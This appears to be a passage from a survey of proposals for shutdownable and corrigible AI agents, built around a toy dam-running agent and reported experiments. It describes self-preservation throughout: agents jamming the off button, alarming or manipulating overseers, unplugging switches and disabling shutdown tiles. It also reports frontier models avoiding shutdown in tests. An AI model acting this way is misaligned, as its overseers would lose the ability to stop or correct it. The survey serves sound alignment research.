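A simple approach is to give the agent a fixed payoff for shutting down. Suppose running the dam is worth 100 to the agent, and there is a 20% chance that the council will press the button. The agent could jam the button, or it could alarm the council and raise the chance of a press to 90%. Either trick costs it 1 if it goes on running. Its expected payoffs are:

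| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Jam the button | Alarm the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 99 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99.9 |
| 150 | 110 | 99 | 144.9 |

If the payoff for shutting down is too low, the agent jams the button. If the payoff is too high, the agent tries to get the council to press the button, and might even do damage on purpose if it can't reach the button itself. A payoff of 100 works here, but if heavy rain made running the dam worth 130, jamming the button would again be the best choice.

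Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way round this. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent system could just take control of the guard or the explosives first, so he looked for a way to make it not care. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the compensation adjusts itself:

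$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses}\\ U_S+f(a) & \text{if somebody presses}\end{cases}\qquad f(a)=E[U_N\mid\text{no press},a]-E[U_S\mid\text{press},a]$$

*U*<sub>N</sub> is the utility of the normal task, *U*<sub>S</sub> is a utility that rewards shutting down properly, and *a* is what the agent does before it finds out whether anyone presses the button. The term *f* adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on and subtracts what it expects from shutting down, so its expected total is the same with or without a press, whatever it does beforehand. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up anything to change the chance of a press.

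It also gives up nothing to keep the button useful. Suppose the agent is writing new software for the gates. Making the gates respond to the stop command takes effort worth 0.01. If it skips this and the council presses the button, the gates keep moving, which *U*<sub>S</sub> scores at −1,000:

| | Total if nobody presses | *U*<sub>S</sub> if somebody presses | Compensation | Total if somebody presses |
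|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the gates to the button | 99.99 | 0 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| Don't connect them | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The compensation cancels the whole loss of 1,000, so the agent doesn't make the effort. For the same reason, it wouldn't spend 0.01 on telling the council about a fault if the only effect were to help the council decide whether to press the switch. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists making the agent want to keep the switch as an aim of this line of research, and this design doesn't achieve it.

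Compensating the agent for being shut down has another flaw, which is that the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss will bring it 10 on heads and nothing on tails. If it just watches, it values the toss at 5. But if it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so it values this plan at 10. It therefore gains by arranging to be shut down after bad news. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory and think a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix it. They are less hopeful about fixing the agent's neglect of the button, because the compensation itself causes that neglect. Telling the agent to preserve the button above all else wouldn't work either, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

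### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have no preference between being stopped and carrying on. These agents would have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent can prefer five good seasons to five bad ones, but has no preference between running for one season and running for five.

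Lacking a preference between one season and five differs from being indifferent between them, because the lack of preference persists when someone adds a small bonus to five. An indifferent agent would then choose five.

Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is. Suppose a short run at the dam is worth 10, a long one is worth 100, and the two are equally likely. Jamming the button guarantees a long run but lowers the value of either run by 1. An ordinary agent jams it, because 99 is more than the expected 55 from leaving it alone. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each length, 9 with 10 for a short run and 99 with 100 for a long one. Jamming is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves the button alone.

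The agent wouldn't give up anything to repair the button either, or to warn the council of a fault if the warning could only bring forward its shutdown. POST therefore only keeps the agent from resisting shutdown. A designer could still make the agent prefer honest reporting when it compares runs of the same length.

To train agents in this way, researchers use a reward called DReST, which shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested it on simple agents in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square. They scored each agent on usefulness, how well it did for the length it chose, and on neutrality:

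$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_{l}P(l)\log_2 P(l)$$

With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each one half the time scores 1, one that chooses one of them 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger neural networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then gave the language models a kind of choice that was not in the training, in which a model could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Cullen and colleagues report these results:

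| | Qwen without DReST | Qwen with DReST | Llama without DReST | Llama with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The second row looks like near-complete success, but the first doesn't. An agent that fully met Thornley's standard would never give anything up to influence shutdown, but Qwen did so with probability 0.30. Still, the training changed behaviour in situations it hadn't covered, which is what a designer would need.

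The design lowers performance when a longer run would be better. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a gridworld where an agent can extend its run to collect more coins. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100, a neutral agent that splits its choices evenly collects 50.5 on average, compared with 100 for an ordinary agent. It still gets the maximum usefulness score, because usefulness is measured only against agents that ran for the same length. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know about this gap. How much the gap matters depends on why a run might end. Nobody wants the agent at the dam to extend its run against the council's wishes, but the council would want it to pay for a backup generator, which the agent wouldn't do if the generator's only use were to keep it running.

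Another drawback, according to Hudson (2025) in *Corrigibility Transformation*, is that very unlikely run lengths can dominate the agent's choices. Suppose an action loses 5 if the agent runs for one season and gains 10 if it runs for fifty, and the chance of fifty is one in a thousand. The action loses almost 5 on average, but an agent that gave both lengths equal weight would value it at +2.5 and take it.

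### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, splits the agent's utility into five parts, or heads, and weights them so that the safety heads always outweigh the task. The setting is a version of the partially observable off-switch game in which the agent can also send messages. If the task is worth between −10 and 10, and any impact that counts scores at least 0.5 below zero, these weights meet the paper's conditions:

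| Head | What scores well | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for the principal's approval | 73 |
| Switch access | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before | 43 |
| Truthfulness | Saying nothing false | 42 |
| Low impact | Leaving future options much as they would be if the agent did nothing | 41 |
| Task | Doing the job | 1 |

Acting without approval moves the deference score from +1 to −1, which loses the agent 146. It could gain at most 145 in return (84 from truthfulness, 41 from low impact and 20 from the task), so it waits. Nayebi proves that the agent always waits, whatever each side knows and however often the principal errs.

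In the file-deletion game, an agent that wanted only what the user wanted would bypass her half the time, but Nayebi's agent never does. Waiting in silence would lower the expected payoff from 7/4 to 1, but the agent can raise it to 2 by telling her which code it has. Its reason to tell her comes from the task head, because silence also earns the full score for truthfulness. The agent is therefore designed to be honest, but it volunteers information only when that helps with the task. If the task went better with the council uninformed, the top three heads would give the agent no reason to speak up.

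Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create further agents with the same values, allowing for some error in how well the agent has learned each head. This requires every safety margin to exceed 2*S*γ/(1 − γ), where *γ* is the discount factor and *S* is the sum of the five heads' largest scores. The margin for the low-impact head can't exceed that head's weight, and the other conditions make *S* more than 4.5 times that weight. So *γ* has to be below 0.1, which means the agent values each round at less than a tenth of the one before. An agent that cared more about the future might disobey once to get better scores later, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. The limit on the chance of failure also rises quickly with the number of rounds. When *γ* is 0.05, the limit is about 168,000 times higher for five rounds than for one, so the agent would have to learn the heads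 almost perfectly.

Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that someone has tampered with will ever break the rules, although an inspector can efficiently check a limited number of steps.

### Giving the agent a free way to refuse

Hudson's design starts by letting the agent refuse correction at no cost, which makes sabotage a waste of effort. It then rewards each action according to what it would achieve if the agent refused, and adds a small bonus *δ* for accepting:

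$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbf 1[i=1]$$

Here *Q* is the long-run value of an action under the original goal, *i* is 1 if the agent accepts correction and 0 if it refuses, and *a*₀ is the action combined with a refusal. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so what happens to its goal afterwards does not affect its choice.

Suppose the agent has a plan worth 10 that the council will want to stop. Unplugging the off switch costs 1, and the bonus is 0.5:

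| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan, refuse correction | 10 | 10 |
| Carry out the plan, accept correction | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug the switch, refuse correction | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept correction | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent refuses under the original goal, but under the transformed goal it leaves the switch alone and lets the council stop it. Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself. Until a correction arrives, the agent performs as well as it would with the original goal, provided the world doesn't react to which goal it has. To cover agents that the first agent creates, Hudson gives the first agent a free veto over their corrections too, and rewards it for not using the veto.

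The free refusal has to be reliable. If it worked only 80% of the time, the plan would be worth 8 with the switch in place and 9 with it unplugged, so the agent would unplug it. In this example, refusing must work more than 90% of the time. Hudson also notes that the agent has no reason to avoid sabotage when it loses nothing by it, so designers have to make the channel for corrections hard to disrupt.

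In Hudson's first experiment, an agent crossed a gridworld in which one tile sent a legitimate shutdown signal 90% of the time. Over 64 training runs for each of two layouts, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs, about as often as the signal came. No other kind of agent accepted it in more than 10% of runs. Being unable to refuse the signal gave some agents a reason to disable the tile, which they did in 62.5% of runs in one layout and 80% in the other.

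A second experiment tested whether an agent picking fruit would accept a new goal. Agents with the transformation accepted 95% to 98% of the time, while standard agents accepted about 5% of the time. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% where fruit was scarce. Hudson calls these results preliminary and has not yet tested the method on large language models.

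The transformation doesn't make the agent keep the principal informed. Hudson leaves that to the original goal, so a designer who wanted the agent to report its mistakes would have to build that in separately. Accepting corrections also helps only if people know what to correct and notice the problem in time to prevent permanent damage.

### Making corrigibility the whole goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks that adding corrigibility to another goal is fragile, because the other goal keeps giving the agent reasons to resist. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he proposes training an agent to want only to be corrigible. It would obey the people in charge in careful, low-impact ways, report possible problems and keep those people in control. If the council asked it to run the dam, its only reason for doing so would be to serve the council.

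This design builds in active engagement, since reporting problems is part of the agent's goal. But Harms has a theoretical framework and no proof, and at the time of the interview essentially nobody had tested the idea with benchmarks or training runs. An agent like this would also have no moral values of its own, so it would not object to a cruel order. Harms calls the approach extremely dangerous and would prefer that people slow down AI development.

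Paul Christiano's 2017 post, also called *Corrigibility*, takes a different approach to designing a similar agent, which acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. People generally want to know what their AI systems are doing, avoid unpleasant surprises, correct mistakes and stay in control of their resources, so an agent that wants what its overseer wants now will help with all of this. It turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers that, so it needs no finely balanced compensation.

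Christiano contrasts this with an agent that shares the overseer's long-term values and defers only as a means to them. A slight difference in values could turn that agent into an adversary. Christiano's agent can start with an imperfect idea of what the overseer wants and still know that the overseer would like the idea to improve. Suppose the agent at the dam designs its own successors, and each redesign adds an error of 1 to its picture of the council's wishes. If it just passes on its values, an initial error of 8 grows to 9, then 10, and so on. If it also helps the council remove half the error each time, the error falls to 5, then 3.5, and settles near 2. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction. It works only if the initial error is small enough that the agent still wants correction.

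He also expects this to get easier as agents become more capable. Predicting that the overseer would object to a deceptive plan should be much easier than devising the plan.

Yudkowsky's "hard problem of corrigibility" is to build an agent that sees itself as its programmers do, as unfinished and possibly flawed in ways it can't detect. Suppose the agent at the dam calculates that draining the reservoir tonight would be worth a thousand times more than any other plan it has considered. An ordinary agent would drain it, but this one would take the figure as a sign that its calculation might be wrong and ask the council first. One suggestion on Arbital is that the agent could learn such habits by imagining that it was building another AI while prone to error, and asking how it would want that AI to behave.

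This way of reasoning is attractive because it may have a simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values, so aliens building an AI system would want the same thing. But if nobody can write the core down and check it, people would have to rely on training. An agent might seem corrigible while it was weak, then reconsider the principle once it was more intelligent and behave in ways nobody foresaw. Arbital therefore treats this reasoning as a backup to specific measures such as a suspend button. Christiano doubts that the agent would reconsider the principle, because he expects corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons rather than be a rule it reasons about. He accepts that learned corrigibility can't protect against failures of learning itself.

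### Whether such preferences would form and last

A common objection to incomplete preferences is that a competent planner would drop them, because they can lead it into bad trades. Suppose the agent has a long run worth 100. It has no preference between long and short runs, so it may swap this for a short run, and then swap the short run for a long one worth 99, which it likes less than the run it started with. To avoid such losses, it might adopt a full ranking of all runs, and if that ranking put long runs first, it would resist shutdown again.

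Defenders reply that the agent needs only one extra rule: never choose something worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second swap. The agent has to consider its past choices, which is unusual in decision theory but not obviously hard for a machine. This answers the charge that incomplete preferences must be self-defeating, but it doesn't show that an agent that redesigns itself would keep those preferences.

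Christiano's agent faces less pressure to protect its goals. Most agents protect their goals because changing a goal would get in the way of achieving it. Christiano's agent wants what its overseer wants, so it has no such reason to resist when the overseer wants to change it.

Training may also fail to produce the intended preferences. Thorstad discusses a result by Krakovna and Kramár in which an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have done well in training. In a new situation with many ways to carry on and only one way to shut down, most of those goals favour carrying on. Thorstad objects that real systems generalise better than this. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one.

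He also thinks agents may not need an elaborate design to stop when asked. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to, because a command changes what it prefers. In the same way, an agent that cared even moderately about people's wishes could prefer to keep running until someone asked it to stop.

The evidence is mixed. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models maths problems and warned them that requesting another problem would trigger their shutdown. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind later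 found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested, so much of it may have been confusion about conflicting instructions. But nothing important was at stake for these models, so their compliance is weak evidence of how an agent with a strong reason to refuse would behave.

### Obeying a principal who is wrong

A deferential agent does whatever harm its principal mistakenly approves. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the criteria for corrigibility and still leave people worse off, or benefit them while violating those criteria. Nayebi can guarantee that the agent does no net harm in a single round only by assuming that the principal stops every plan that looks worse than shutting down, given what the principal knows, and that shutting down is harmless on average. The second assumption could easily fail if the agent is controlling a dam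 during a storm.

An agent that informs its principal can reduce this harm. In the example at the start, the agent gave up 1.58 by obeying a council that was right 80% of the time. If its reports raised the council's accuracy to 95%, obeying would be worth 9.38, almost as much as the 9.4 from acting alone. An agent that merely doesn't resist would leave the council's accuracy at 80%. But a council that relies on the agent's reports will tend to repeat the agent's mistakes, which are why the designers wanted it to obey.
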